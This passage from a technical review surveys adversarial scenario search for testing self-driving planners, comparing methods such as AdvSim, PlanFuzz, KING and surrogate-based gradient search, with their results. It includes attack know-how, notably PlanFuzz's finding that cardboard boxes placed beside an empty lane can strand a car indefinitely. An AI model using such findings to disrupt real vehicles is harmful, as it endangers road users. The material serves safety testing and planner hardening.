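The search sets the vehicle's acceleration and change in curvature at each time step, so the vehicle cannot jump sideways between steps as it could if the search chose its positions freely. For example, a car at 10 m/s that holds a curvature of 0.01 per metre turns by about 6 degrees and moves half a metre sideways in one second. The search can also change the vehicle's starting position by up to 5 metres, its speed by up to 5 m/s and its heading by up to 45 degrees, so some scenes may differ a lot from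 the recording.

To keep the paths plausible, Wang and colleagues first draw 200,000 random paths for the vehicle and discard any that leave the road, hit another road user or hit the path that the human driver of the ego vehicle took. The search then replaces each path it proposes with the nearest remaining one. Because of this filter, the human driver's path stays free of collisions in every altered scene, so the failures are avoidable in the sense that at least one safe path existed.

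The lidar step deletes the laser points from the vehicle's old position and fills the hole with simulated background. It then inserts simulated points at the new position and removes any points the vehicle would now hide. The search can therefore cause a crash indirectly, for instance by moving a bus so that it hides a pedestrian. A search that edits the planner's object list would miss this failure unless the tester also worked out what the bus hides.

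The score adds three costs:

$$L = \ell_{\text{human}} + \sum_t \ell_{\text{collision}}(t) + \sum_t \ell_{\text{comfort}}(t)$$

The measure of danger has three parts. The first grows as the plan deviates from the human driver's path. The second measures collisions over the length of the plan, and the third covers lane violations, high acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). Most of the experiments leave out the third part because collisions matter most.

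The tests are open-loop. Each system receives one second of lidar data and produces one five-second plan. The ego vehicle follows that plan without revising it, while other road users keep to fixed paths. Replanning roughly halved collisions for one of the planners that Cao and colleagues tested, so the collision rates here are probably higher than they would be in closed loop.

### Comparing search algorithms

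Wang and colleagues tried five black-box algorithms on P3, a learned system that predicts which parts of the road other users will occupy and plans around them. In the unmodified scenes, P3's plans led to a collision 8.5% of the time.

| Algorithm | Queries per scene | Collision rate | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian optimisation | 75 | 28.5% | 0.06 |
| Genetic algorithm | 1,600 | 23.3% | 1.33 |
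| Natural evolution strategies | 400 | 19.1% | 0.33 |
| Random search | 100 | 14.7% | 0.08 |
| Bandit gradient estimation | 100 | 14.6% | 0.08 |

Random search here changes one control at a time, keeping the change if it raises the score and applying the opposite change otherwise. The genetic algorithm keeps 32 candidate paths and breeds new ones from the highest-scoring ones over 50 generations. Natural evolution strategies estimate a gradient from random changes, much as HopSkipJump does, but weight each change by its score instead of +1 or −1. The bandit method also estimates a gradient and reuses information from earlier steps to save queries.

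Bayesian optimisation uses its first 20 queries to build a statistical model of the score. For any untried path, the model gives an expected score μ and an uncertainty σ, and the algorithm next tries the path with the highest μ + 3σ. Suppose one path has an expected score of 0.6 with an uncertainty of 0.05, and another has 0.4 with 0.2. The totals are 0.75 and 1.0, so the algorithm tries the second path, which may turn out to be harmless but has a less certain score.

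The query budgets differ by a factor of 20, so the table does not rank the algorithms on the same number of queries. Bayesian optimisation is still clearly ahead, because it did best with the fewest queries, and 75 queries would give the genetic algorithm barely two generations. Wang and colleagues think it won because there are few numbers to choose and the score changes too abruptly for gradient estimates. Elsewhere they give its collision rate as 32.0%, with every other measurement unchanged, so one of the two figures is probably a mistake, but Bayesian optimisation comes first with either.

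Changing the paths of two vehicles at once raised the collision rate from 32.0% to 33.5%, but changing five lowered it to 26.9%. Wang and colleagues suggest that plausible combinations of paths become harder to find as the number of vehicles grows.

They then ran Bayesian optimisation against four systems.

| System | Collisions in original scenes | Collisions in altered scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation learning | 20.4% | 25.2% |
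| Neural Motion Planner | 14.5% | 42.2% |
| PLT | 12.1% | 31.6% |
| P3 | 8.5% | 32.0% |

On average, the collision rate rose from 13.9% to 32.8%, or about 2.4 times. The paper's summary of "over 200% more" is too high. The original rates are far above what would be acceptable on a road, partly because Wang and colleagues selected scenes in which the ego vehicle interacts with others. The imitation learner, which copies human paths directly, was the worst system in the original scenes but the hardest to make worse. For the Neural Motion Planner, the detector's average precision also fell from 81.7% to 72.7%, so perception errors may have led to some of the extra collisions.

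A tester can also use the scenes for training. Retraining P3 on such scenes cut its collision rate in altered scenes from 32.0% to 17.7%, compared with 21.1% after extra training on difficult recorded scenes. The test scenes appear to come from searches against the old version of P3, so a new search against the retrained version might well find more failures.

Recent work keeps the score but changes what the search controls. *Dynasto* (2026) uses a genetic algorithm to search over a scenario's starting conditions, with one full rollout per candidate. *Safety-Critical Scenarios Emerge from Initial Scenes* (2026) uses scores from black-box rollouts to train a generator of starting scenes by reinforcement learning, which spreads the computation spent on rollouts over many scenes.

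### PlanFuzz and decisions that flip

Some planner outputs do not obviously vary by degree. A behavioural planner, the layer that chooses between actions such as cruising, stopping and changing lane, may switch from "drive on" to "stop" when an object moves by one centimetre. In *Too Afraid to Drive*, Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022) built PlanFuzz to find cases where such a planner stops or gives up a manoeuvre for no good reason. They call these denial-of-service vulnerabilities because an attacker could strand the car with ordinary objects.

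One case from Baidu Apollo shows the problem. Apollo treats a lane as blocked if the free width is less than the car's width, 2.11 metres. It also keeps 0.4 metres clear of every stationary obstacle, even one outside the lane. Suppose the lane is 2.7 metres wide and a cardboard box stands just outside its left edge, which leaves 2.3 metres. A second box then approaches the right edge from outside:

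| Second box's distance from the lane | Free width | Margin over 2.11 m | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 m | 2.30 m | 0.19 m | Drive on |
| 0.30 m | 2.20 m | 0.09 m | Drive on |
| 0.20 m | 2.10 m | −0.01 m | Stop |

The car stops permanently even though the lane is empty throughout. The decision column doesn't change until the last row, so it can't guide a search before then. The margin column can, but its values are available only inside the program. PlanFuzz reads the planner's source code, finds the comparisons that lead to a stop decision, and measures how far each is from changing its result. It combines these measurements with the number of steps left in the program's flow into a single distance. A genetic algorithm then moves the objects to reduce that distance.

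The distance shows how close the planner is to stopping, but a stop is often correct, for instance when a box lies in the lane. PlanFuzz therefore needs a separate test of error, which Wan and colleagues call a planning invariant. It consists of a driving situation, constraints on the surrounding objects and the behaviour that the planner should keep to. One invariant for lane following, in simplified form, is

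$$\text{every stationary object is off the road} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{the planner does not stop}$$

Other invariants cover pedestrians on the pavement and vehicles whose drivers do not intend to enter the ego vehicle's lane. PlanFuzz places objects at random and then moves each to the nearest position that meets an invariant's constraints, so any stop the objects cause violates that invariant.

Wan and colleagues tested two versions of Apollo and one of Autoware, another open-source driving system, in eight driving situations. They found seven vulnerabilities in Apollo and two in Autoware, and manual checks found no false alarms. At a stop sign, for example, Apollo waits for vehicles that arrived first, and it counted a bicycle parked off the road as one of them. A car following close behind, near the left edge of the lane, could make Apollo abandon a lane change. Eight of the nine vulnerabilities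 could keep the self-driving car from reaching its destination, and the other could cause an emergency stop.

To measure the value of the distance, they replaced the guided search with random sampling and kept everything else the same. Random sampling still found all nine within the 24-hour limit, but took 208 seconds on average instead of 46. Much of that gap comes from the box example, which took random sampling 1,278 seconds and the guided search 165. Without it, the averages are about 74 and 32 seconds. The comparison used starting scenes in which the full version of PlanFuzz had already succeeded, which favours the full version. A general-purpose fuzzer with neither the distance nor the constraints found none of the nine.

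PlanFuzz needs the source code and some manual annotation, so it is not a black-box method, but an attacker can exploit its findings without either. Most of the effort goes into the search, which is done once on a copy of the software. In a simulation of the complete Autoware system, two cardboard boxes beside an empty single-lane road made the car stop about 10 metres away, and it was still there half an hour later.

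### Making the planner's optimisation harder

An obstacle can also interfere with how a planner computes its path. Vemprala and Kapoor (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Optimization based Planners*, studied planners that minimise a weighted sum of two penalties, one for an uneven or inefficient path and one for coming too close to obstacles. A moving adversary is an obstacle, so its position changes the function that the planner minimises.

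Some functions are much harder to minimise than others. The Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives, describes how steeply the cost curves in each direction, and its condition number is the ratio of the strongest curvature to the weakest:

$$\kappa = \lambda_{\max}/\lambda_{\min}$$

(This κ is unrelated to the path curvature above.) The steepest direction limits the step size of plain gradient descent, so progress is slow in the flattest direction. With a step size of 1/λ<sub>max</sub>, the error in the flattest direction is multiplied by 1 − 1/κ at each step. Removing 99% of it takes 7 steps if κ is 2, but about 460 if κ is 100. The solvers that Vemprala and Kapoor attacked estimate the objective's curvature as they run, which reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. A planner in a moving vehicle has a deadline, so a slow solution can be as bad as no solution.

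An outside adversary cannot compute κ but can watch the target move, so Vemprala and Kapoor use the angle between the target's observed velocity and its normal velocity as a score. They reason that a large change of course in response to an obstacle is a sign of a sensitive, badly conditioned problem. The score is a loose proxy, because a planner may also swerve sharply for good reason, but unlike the other scores in this section, it requires nothing from inside the target or its simulator.

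The attack was designed around Bayesian optimisation, but the experiments use a faster rule of thumb that gave similar positions. The adversary observes which way the target is turning and moves to that side, against the direction of the target's escape. The adversary never exceeds the target's speed, and both know the map and each other's state. The table gives the share of 100 trials in which the target reached its goal on a map crowded with obstacles.

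| Planner and solver | Weight on collision cost | No adversary | With adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loco, BFGS | Default | 98% | 10% |
| Loco, BFGS | Higher | 99% | 53% |
| Fast, L-BFGS | Default | 84% | 11% |
| Fast, L-BFGS | Higher | 100% | 52% |
| Fast, SLSQP | Default | 88% | 16% |
| Fast, SLSQP | Higher | 100% | 44% |

Nearly all the failures were collisions with fixed obstacles on the map, and the target hit the adversary in at most 8% of trials. When the adversary flew in a random straight line instead, the target reached its goal 90% of the time, so the adversary's positions mattered.

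It is less clear that bad conditioning caused the collisions. The condition number spiked during attacks on the Loco planner, and the solvers needed more iterations. But the solvers also needed more iterations on a map with few obstacles, where collisions with its obstacles were rare. On the crowded map, the adversary may instead have driven the target into tight spots from which a solver could find no way out, a cause that Vemprala and Kapoor also mention.

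Both planners are for quadrotor drones, and both treat collisions as a penalty that the solver can trade against smoothness. The driving planner of Eiras and colleagues treats collision avoidance as a hard constraint instead, and Vemprala and Kapoor left that type of planner for later work. A car must also keep to a lane and has far fewer ways to swerve. The attack identifies a plausible weakness in driving planners but does not show how serious it would be on a road.

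### What SafePlanner gains from the planner's code

In *SafePlanner*, Kim, Han and colleagues (2026) argue that black-box searches waste many rollouts on scenarios that exercise the same part of the planner. Apollo sorts each traffic situation into one of 14 "scenes", such as lane following or a stop sign, and allows only certain transitions between scenes. Kim and colleagues found 80 such transitions in the code and could test 30 of them. They combined these 30 with 32 kinds of behaviour by a nearby vehicle, such as cutting in from the left while slowing down, to produce 712 starting scenarios.

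A genetic algorithm then alters the other vehicle's position, manoeuvre and speed. The score is a weighted sum of three averages: the car's distance from that vehicle, its distance from the centre of the target lane and the difference between its heading and the lane's. A run fails if the car collides, stays still for too long or does not complete its mission.

Kim and colleagues found 520 failures in 20,635 test cases and traced them to 15 causes, 14 of them new. In one, Apollo crosses a stop line and then recalculates its route. It then classifies the situation as lane following, but only the stop-sign scene can remove the virtual wall that Apollo places at the line, so the car waits there forever. In another, Apollo does not change lanes because the lane centres are 3.88 metres apart and its limit is 3.8. After Kim and colleagues patched four of the causes, the failures from those causes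 disappeared.

They also removed parts of the method to see what each contributed. Over nine hours, purely random testing found 4 distinct bugs, 40% of the full method's total. Removing either the structured scenarios or the genetic algorithm reduced the number of bugs found by 30%. Knowledge of the code and guidance from the score therefore contributed about equally here, though the counts are small.

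SafePlanner is not strictly black-box, because its starting scenarios come from Apollo's code and its diagnosis relies on Apollo's internal messages. Its genetic algorithm needs little more than positions and lane geometry, which any simulator can supply. The diagnosis may be the larger benefit to a tester, since a black-box search would have returned 520 failures and left the engineers to work out that they came from 15 problems.

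In at least 407 of the 520 failures, the car got stuck or missed its goal without crashing, and the score has no term that directly measures either outcome. The score also averages over the whole run, so a brief moment of danger has little effect on it. If another car stays 20 metres away for 29 seconds and comes within 1 metre for one second, the average distance is still above 19 metres.

### Near misses that never become failures

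In the example at the start of this section, a smaller distance meant a more dangerous scenario because only the gap at cut-in changed. Suppose instead that the three rollouts come from different situations. In the rollout with a closest distance of 0.5 metres, a car passes in the next lane on a narrow road, and both cars hold their lanes. In the rollout with 4 metres, a car ahead brakes hard, and the ego vehicle would have hit it at a slightly higher speed. A search guided by distance would concentrate on the passing car and could use all its rollouts reducing 0.5 metres to 0.4.

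The AdvSim experiments tested this directly. When Wang and colleagues scored scenes only by how close the altered vehicle came to the ego vehicle, the search produced collisions in 13.5% of scenes, compared with 32.0% for their own score of collision cost plus deviation from the human path. Scoring only comfort and lane violations produced collisions in 9.0%, hardly more than the 8.5% in the original scenes. Closest distance did work in the truck tests of Warner and colleagues, where a single vehicle cut in ahead, so coming closer nearly always meant more danger.

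Even when a search guided by a distance score finds crashes, it may keep finding the same type. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Conflicts to Collisions*, examined 100 consecutive steps of AV-Fuzzer, an earlier genetic search for collisions, and found that most of its crashes were of one type. The algorithm keeps breeding from the few scenarios with the smallest distances and discards dangerous ones in which the cars are not yet close.

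They address this by searching first for conflicts, which they define as two vehicles reaching the same place within a short time of each other. If another car arrives at a crossing point well after the ego vehicle, they raise the other car's speed by 1 m/s until it reaches that point. Over 100 metres, an increase from 10 to 11 m/s makes it arrive 0.9 seconds sooner. The first stage favours scenarios with many conflicts, and only the second tries to turn them into crashes by reducing the distance between vehicles. In tests of Apollo on a straight road, this method found up to 12 types of collision, compared with 6 for AV-Fuzzer and 10 for MOSAT.

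Replacing distance with another standard measure does not remove the problem. *Evaluation of automated driving system safety metrics with logged vehicle trajectory data* (2024) compared three danger metrics with what could have happened on recorded paths, and found both false alarms and misses. Time to collision missed a dangerous case because it did not count the other car as the vehicle ahead. Another metric, which treats cars as circles, raised an alarm when no collision was near. A search that maximises a metric will tend to find its false alarms, since they score as high as real danger.

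A high score can also lead to a crash that reveals nothing about the planner. *Generating Critical Scenarios for Testing Automated Driving Systems* (2024) excludes collisions in which another road user runs into the ego vehicle from the side or behind, or appears too close for any system to react. It also counts repeated contact with the same obstacle only once. *Teach-to-Crash* (2026) tests whether a collision was avoidable by checking whether the ego vehicle ever had 5 metres of free space to one side, or a clear distance ahead of more than

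$$d_{\text{stop}} = \frac{v^2}{2a} + 1.5$$

with braking *a* of 6.5 m/s². At 12 m/s, that is 12.6 metres. The test is generous, because one such moment at any time in the run is enough, and most cars have a clear road at some point before a crash. *Teach-to-Crash* itself treats a positive result as only weak evidence of a fault that engineers could correct.

Scenarios that are dangerous but avoidable may still cause few failures. *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) modifies scenarios to meet a formal definition of danger and then runs planners in them. A reactive planner failed in 8% of the modified scenarios, compared with 1% of the originals. Diffusion Planner, a learned planner, failed in 11% compared with 8%, though given the uncertainty the difference could be close to zero. In one group of scenarios, where another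 car brakes in front of the ego vehicle, the failure rate rose from 2% to 15% for Diffusion Planner and from 9% to 58% for Flow Planner, another learned planner. No measure of the scene alone could have predicted this difference between the two planners.

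## What gradients add when the target is a planner

Gradients help a search for planner failures, but less than the results on image classifiers would suggest. In the most direct comparison, *KING* (Hanselmann, Renz and colleagues, 2022) tested a gradient-based search against five black-box methods with the same computing time. The gradient-based search found collisions in 82.5% of scenarios and the best black-box method in 68.3%. On image classifiers, the black-box Boundary Attack needs tens of thousands of times as many network passes as the gradient-based DeepFool.

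A search against a planner usually changes far fewer numbers, which makes gradients less valuable, but each query takes far more compute, which makes them more valuable.

### Image classifiers and planners compared

| | Image classifier | Driving planner |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers the search can change | 150,528 for one ImageNet picture | 8 or 12 for a car's recent positions, 160 for its controls over 20 seconds |
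| Meaning of a small change | Distance between pixel values | No agreed measure, usually limits on how a car can move |
| Cost of one query | One pass through a network, well under a second | From about 1.4 seconds to about 1.4 GPU-hours |
| Feedback over time | None | The planner reacts at every step, which changes its later inputs |
| Repeatability | Same picture, same label, unless the classifier is randomised | Varies with traffic and random sampling |
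| Where derivatives break | Mainly in defences that hide them | Simulator, tracker, discrete choices, renderer |

The number of variables matters because, in the linear model of Goodfellow and colleagues, changing all *n* inputs in the right directions shifts the score about √*n* times as far as changing them at random. That factor is about 388 for an ImageNet picture, 13 for 160 vehicle controls and 3 for the 8 or 12 coordinates that Li and colleagues search in DTP-Attack. Planners are not linear, so these factors are only a rough guide, but they fit Zhang and colleagues' result on Apolloscape, where a particle swarm searching over 12 numbers did about as well as gradients.

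The number of variables is small because of what the search changes, not because the target is a planner. A search that altered the camera images of an end-to-end planner could have to adjust about 24 million pixel values per frame (six cameras at 848 by 1,600 pixels), and would need gradients at least as much as an image attack does.

How much gradients help also depends on how large a change is allowed. In image attacks, the permitted change is so small that a random one almost never works. Limits on changes to a vehicle's path are often looser. Zhang and colleagues allow 1 metre, because a car 1.7 metres wide in the centre of a 3.7-metre lane can move that far and stay in its lane. KING sets no limit on the distance from the original path and only penalises vehicles for leaving the road or getting too close to each other. With that much freedom, there are many ways to cause a crash, and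 plain random search found a crash in two thirds of the scenarios.

How long a query takes depends mostly on the planner's input. In the KING experiments, 20 seconds of simulated driving took about 1.4 seconds to compute because the planner received a simple overhead grid. Wang and colleagues' AdvSim queries, which included simulated lidar, took about 3 seconds each. At that speed, the 1.2 million queries reported in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* would take six weeks for a single scenario. Photorealistic video takes much longer, about 1.4 GPU-hours for a 5.4-second clip. Measuring the effect of each of 160 controls separately takes 160 extra rollouts, whereas one rollout and a backward pass give all 160 effects as a gradient.

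Feedback makes that gradient harder to compute. If a nearby car brakes at step 10, the planner sees a different scene at step 11 and may brake too, which changes the scene at step 12. An exact derivative has to account for all of these reactions. Over a rollout of 80 steps, small effects can grow or fade. An effect multiplied by 1.1 at each step would become about 2,000 times larger, while one multiplied by 0.9 would almost disappear.

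Rollouts do not always repeat exactly, either. When Hanselmann and colleagues evaluated one planner three times on the same 82 intersection routes in CARLA, its collision rate averaged 17.5% with a standard deviation of 1.9 points. Such noise is a particular problem for searches that estimate gradients by comparing rollouts. Suppose a small change in steering lowers *r* by 0.02, but *r* varies by 0.2 between identical runs. It would take about 200 pairs of rollouts just to reduce the noise to the size of the effect. Computing the derivative within a single run avoids the comparison, but the derivative then describes only that run. A tester can often fix the random seed, which an attacker on a road cannot do.

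Derivatives break in four main places:

- **The simulator.** CARLA's physics engine does not supply derivatives, so a searcher has to approximate the cars' motion with a simpler model.
- **The tracker.** In the tests of Sadeghi and colleagues, a detection 1.99 metres from an existing track joins it and one 2.01 metres away does not. A derivative taken on either side gives no warning of the jump.
- **Discrete choices.** PDM-Closed drives the best of 15 candidate plans. A small change in traffic may leave the choice unchanged until another candidate suddenly wins.
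- **The renderer.** CARLA's graphics engine has no derivatives. A neural video generator has them in principle, but computing them for every step of a search is too expensive.

### KING's partial gradient

KING avoids all four by taking the gradient only through a model of vehicle motion. It uses the same kinematic bicycle model as AdvSim and searches over the acceleration and steering of nearby vehicles. Each iteration has four steps:

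1. Run the scenario with the planner driving.
2. Compute a cost: the average distance between the ego vehicle and the nearest adversarial vehicle, plus the penalties for leaving the road or coming too close to another adversary.
3. Differentiate the cost with respect to every control of the adversarial vehicles, treating the ego vehicle's controls as fixed.
4. Adjust the controls to lower the cost, and run the planner again.

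The shortcut is in step 3. Let *s* be the positions, headings and speeds of all vehicles, *f* the motion model and *a*⁰ the ego vehicle's controls. The full effect of one state on the next is

$$\frac{ds_{t+1}}{ds_t} = \frac{\partial f}{\partial s_t} + \frac{\partial f}{\partial a^0_t}\,\frac{\partial a^0_t}{\partial s_t}$$

The first term describes how the vehicles keep moving. The second describes how the planner reacts, and computing it requires differentiating through the renderer and the planner. KING drops the second term.

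For example, suppose the car ahead brakes slightly harder and ends up 1 metre closer to the ego vehicle. If the planner responds by falling back 0.6 metres, the gap shrinks by only 0.4 metres. KING's gradient omits this response and treats the gap as shrinking by the full metre, so it has the right direction but the wrong size. If the planner falls back 1.2 metres, the gap grows by 0.2 metres and the gradient points the wrong way. The next rollout includes the planner's actual response, so KING only counts collisions that occur in the rollout, but it can waste iterations. Hanselmann and colleagues expect the omission to matter more for planners that react well.

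### KING against black-box search

The comparison covered 80 routes in CARLA with one, two or four adversarial vehicles and allowed up to 180 seconds of computing per route. The planner, AIM-BEV, is learned and receives a perfect overhead view of the road. A search succeeded if the ego vehicle hit an adversarial vehicle and all adversarial vehicles stayed on the road without hitting each other. The middle columns give the computing time needed to find a collision in half the scenarios.

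| Method | Success rate | Time, one vehicle | Time, four vehicles | Time per iteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 66.7% | 9.3 s | 15.2 s | 1.4 s |
| Bayesian optimisation | 65.0% | 11.9 s | 22.1 s | 1.7 s |
| SimBA | 64.2% | 14.1 s | 19.7 s | 1.4 s |
| CMA-ES | 68.3% | 9.3 s | 9.4 s | 1.4 s |
| Bandit gradient estimation | 29.6% | not reached | not reached | 4.4 s |
| Full gradients | 75.8% | 19.3 s | 14.7 s | 3.3 s |
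| KING | 82.5% | 10.0 s | 6.4 s | 1.9 s |

SimBA is a greedy form of random search, and CMA-ES is an evolutionary method that learns which combinations of changes tend to work. KING's advertised "20% higher success rate" is a relative improvement over CMA-ES, equal to 14 percentage points.

With one adversarial vehicle, gradients were hardly necessary for the easier half of the scenarios, as random search reached a 50% success rate slightly sooner than KING did. With four vehicles, where the search covers 640 numbers, KING was clearly faster. But KING's lead in final success rate did not grow steadily with the number of variables. It led the best black-box method by about 19 percentage points with one vehicle, 8 with two and 10 with four. Other factors evidently matter too, although each rate comes from only 80 scenarios.

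Full gradients through the planner and renderer are more accurate than KING's partial ones, but they did worse against this planner, probably because they were slower. The time limit allows about 55 iterations with full gradients and 95 with KING, so the experiment does not show which gradient is better per iteration.

Bayesian optimisation did no better than random search in the KING tests, although it did best in the AdvSim tests. The AdvSim tests used a different planner and score, and also let the search change the vehicle's starting position. The bandit method did poorly in both studies, but it only estimates gradients, so its failure is not evidence against using exact gradients. KING's distance cost also changes more smoothly than the AdvSim score, so it is better suited to gradient-based search.

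KING also caused TransFuser, an end-to-end planner that uses cameras and lidar, to collide in about 80% of scenarios with four adversarial vehicles, even though CARLA's renderer is not differentiable. Hanselmann and colleagues did not run the black-box methods on TransFuser, so the size of any advantage from gradients there is unknown. A rule-based driver with full knowledge of the scene found a safe path in about 80% of scenarios for either planner, so most of the failures were avoidable.

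They then retrained AIM-BEV on avoidable KING scenarios and tested it on held-out ones. By construction, the original planner crashed in all of these. Further training on ordinary data alone reduced the collision rate to 57%. The other vehicles' paths were fixed, so driving a little differently could be enough to miss them. Adding the KING scenarios to the training data reduced the rate to 29%. It also cut the collision rate at CARLA's hand-crafted intersections from 17.5% to 8.1%, compared with 19.5% after further training on ordinary data alone. The intersection result is better evidence of safer driving, because nobody had tuned those intersections to the original planner.

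### A surrogate built from the planner's own head

KING still runs the planner in every iteration, which becomes impractical when the input is photorealistic video. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues, University of Stuttgart and Mercedes-Benz, October 2026) describes a way to search without running the renderer.

An end-to-end planner has a perception part, which turns camera images into internal features, and a planning head, which turns those features into a path. Seyam and colleagues copy the planning head, freeze its weights and replace the perception part with a small network called an adapter:

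$$\hat\pi(b) = f_{\text{head}}\big(A_\theta(b)\big)$$

Here *b* is the true scene as a list of vehicles, lanes, the ego vehicle's state and the route instruction. *A*<sub>θ</sub> is the adapter, which has 0.83 million adjustable weights, compared with 86 million in SparseDrive and 92 million in DiffusionDrive, the two planners tested. Its training data are the internal features and final path recorded while running each planner on nuScenes. The adapter learns to turn the true scene into features that match the recorded ones and make the frozen head produce the recorded path. DiffusionDrive scores several candidate paths and follows the highest-scoring one, so the surrogate replaces that abrupt choice with a smooth one to keep the derivatives usable.

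The search then moves one adversarial vehicle, again by changing its acceleration and steering. The objective function draws this vehicle towards the path that the surrogate predicts for the ego vehicle and makes the two arrive at the same time. Other terms keep the adversary on the road, clear of other traffic and within realistic limits. Gradients pass through the surrogate, which replans as the adversary moves, so this search accounts for the ego vehicle's predicted reaction, which KING leaves out.

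A single search tends to find the same failure repeatedly, so Seyam and colleagues use MAP-Elites, a method that divides the possible attacks into a grid and keeps the best one in each cell. Their grid has 25 cells, defined by the angle of approach and the difference in arrival times. For each recorded scene, they run up to 60 searches of 40 gradient steps, then keep the attack that comes closest to the ego vehicle.

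They also looked for an escape path, which had to be feasible and clear the attacker by at least 4 metres after a one-second reaction delay. They discarded the roughly 15% of attacks that had no such path. They rendered 50 of the remaining scenes per planner as six-camera video and used the escape paths as the correct answers in training.

### How accurate the surrogate is

On 5,119 ordinary nuScenes samples, the surrogate's path differed from the real planner's by about 0.6 metres on average, roughly as much as the planner's path differed from the human driver's. Its collision predictions were useful but far from exact. The published rates imply that the SparseDrive surrogate predicted about 78 collisions, including about 47 of the 82 that the planner actually had. The DiffusionDrive surrogate predicted about 55, including about 37 of that planner's 68.

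In a harder test, using rendered attacks, the unmodified SparseDrive hit the attacker in 32 of its 50 scenes and DiffusionDrive in 26 of 50. So even with a copy of the target's planning head, a third to a half of the attacks failed on the complete planner. Some of these may have been near misses on the surrogate too, since the search keeps the closest attack even if it doesn't end in contact. In others, the planner's perception may have given the head different features than the adapter did.

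### The estimate of 4,300 GPU-hours

The search took about 30 GPU-hours per planner, and rendering the 50 chosen scenes took another 70. Seyam and colleagues estimate that a gradient-free search with the real planner and renderer would have taken about 4,300 GPU-hours. The figures in the study roughly reproduce this:

$$50 \text{ scenes} \times 60 \text{ renders} \times 1.4 \text{ GPU-hours} = 4{,}200 \text{ GPU-hours}$$

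The remaining difference is small enough to be due to rounding. Nobody ran the gradient-free search, so its figure was calculated, while the figure it is compared with was measured.

The calculation assumes that 60 candidates per scene would be enough. In the AdvSim tests, Bayesian optimisation used 75 queries per scene and the genetic algorithm used 1,600. Using 75 would raise the total to 5,250 GPU-hours. A renderer that needs less compute would lower the total, since the 1.4 GPU-hours apply to one video generator. Both approaches must also render the final training scenes, so the saving in GPU-hours is about 40-fold for the whole job, compared with 140-fold for the search alone.

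Most of this saving comes from leaving out the renderer, and a black-box search could use the surrogate too. The 30 GPU-hours covered at most about 120,000 gradient steps on the 50 scenes, or around one second per step, which is fast enough for thousands of black-box queries per scene. Seyam and colleagues did not run a black-box search on the surrogate, so their study does not measure how much the gradients themselves contributed. KING's results suggest that gradients would help, but by far less than a factor of 140.

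### What fine-tuning gained, and for which planner

Seyam and colleagues fine-tuned each planning head on its 50 scenes mixed with ordinary driving, leaving perception unchanged. They tested the fine-tuned planners on NeuroNCAP, a closed-loop simulator that recreates recorded scenes and adds a stationary, oncoming or crossing vehicle. The table gives collision rates, and those for fine-tuned planners are averages over three training runs.

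| Scenes used for fine-tuning | SparseDrive | DiffusionDrive |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0% | 37.5% |
| Ego vehicle recovering from small errors | 23.8% | 34.7% |
| Scripted stationary and oncoming vehicles | 17.9% | 34.3% |
| Close passes, not aimed at any planner | 19.1% | 38.8% |
| Attacks on the other planner | 15.7% | 30.8% |
| Attacks on the same planner | 12.2% | 19.2% |

Training on attacks against the same planner roughly halved its collisions in the NeuroNCAP scenarios and hardly changed its ordinary driving on nuScenes. The NeuroNCAP scenarios did not come from the search, so this is stronger evidence than a test on more of the same attacks. The DiffusionDrive result is less certain because its standard deviation between training runs was 4.6 points.

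DiffusionDrive gained 18.3 points from training on its own scenes but only 6.7 from training on SparseDrive's. SparseDrive gained 15.8 points from its own scenes and 12.3 from DiffusionDrive's. One likely reason for the difference is that the attacks on DiffusionDrive were mostly cut-ins, while those on SparseDrive also included many head-on approaches and sudden braking. The experiment cannot separate the effect of this mix from that of finer details in each attack, and it covers only two planners. It measures how well the training benefit carries over, not whether one planner's attacks make the other crash.

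Attacks on the planner had an advantage over scripted scenes partly because their training labels were better. The scripted scenes used escape paths from another method as labels. When Seyam and colleagues replaced these with their own escape paths, DiffusionDrive's collision rate fell from 34.3% to 30.8%. Of the 15-point gap between scripted scenes and attacks on the same planner, about 3.5 points came from the labels and the rest from the scenes. Training DiffusionDrive on scripted scenes with the better labels worked exactly as well as training it on attacks against SparseDrive, so attacks on a different planner had no measurable benefit over a simple script.

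### Searching without the planner's internals

Copying a planning head requires the planner's weights, and training the adapter requires a record of the planner's internal features. The developer has both. An outsider could do the same only with a published model such as SparseDrive or with stolen weights.

KING is a gradient-based search that works on a black-box planner, because it needs only the planner's path in each rollout and a model of vehicle motion. *One Diffusion Model, Two Roles* (2026) takes a similar approach with a learned model of traffic, using a diffusion model to generate the adversary's path and steering the generation with a cost that rewards danger. A separate black-box planner drives the ego vehicle in nuPlan and reacts as the scene unfolds.

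The outsider can also build a differentiable stand-in from the planner's behaviour. Rempe, Philion and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior*, did this with a method called STRIVE. They first trained a model on nuScenes that turns a short list of numbers for each vehicle into a realistic path. The search then repeats three steps:

1. Run the real planner among the current paths of the other vehicles.
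2. Adjust the ego vehicle's numbers until the model's path for it matches what the planner did.
3. Use gradients through the model to move the other vehicles towards that path, with a penalty for unlikely driving.

The stand-in only has to imitate the planner in the current scenario, which is much easier than imitating it in general. For a rule-based planner, the stand-in's path still differed from the planner's by 1.23 metres at the end of the search, on a car about 4 metres long. STRIVE nevertheless raised that planner's collision rate from 1.2% in the original scenes to 27.4%, and 87% of the collisions were avoidable. A scenario with ten vehicles took six or seven minutes. Rempe and colleagues found that estimating gradients from repeated rollouts was about 40 times slower, at several hours per scenario. They measured this in a simpler search with one adversarial vehicle, and did not run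 the full comparison against the rule-based planner because of the computing time.

All these methods need to run the target many times, which rules them out for someone who only meets the car on the road.

### Choosing a search

A score-based black-box method is usually enough if the search changes only a few numbers, such as the gap and speed of a cut-in. It is easy to set up and works with any simulator. It is also the better choice when danger has no smooth measure, as when a car waits forever at a stop sign, because gradients then give the search no useful direction. Any comparison should include random search, because it came close to CMA-ES in the KING tests.

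Gradients through vehicle motion are worth using when the search controls several vehicles or many time steps and a rollout takes seconds. An iteration of KING took only about a third longer than one of random search, and KING's success rate was 16 points higher. If the planner reacts well, the search may also need to account for its reaction, either by differentiating through it or by using a surrogate.

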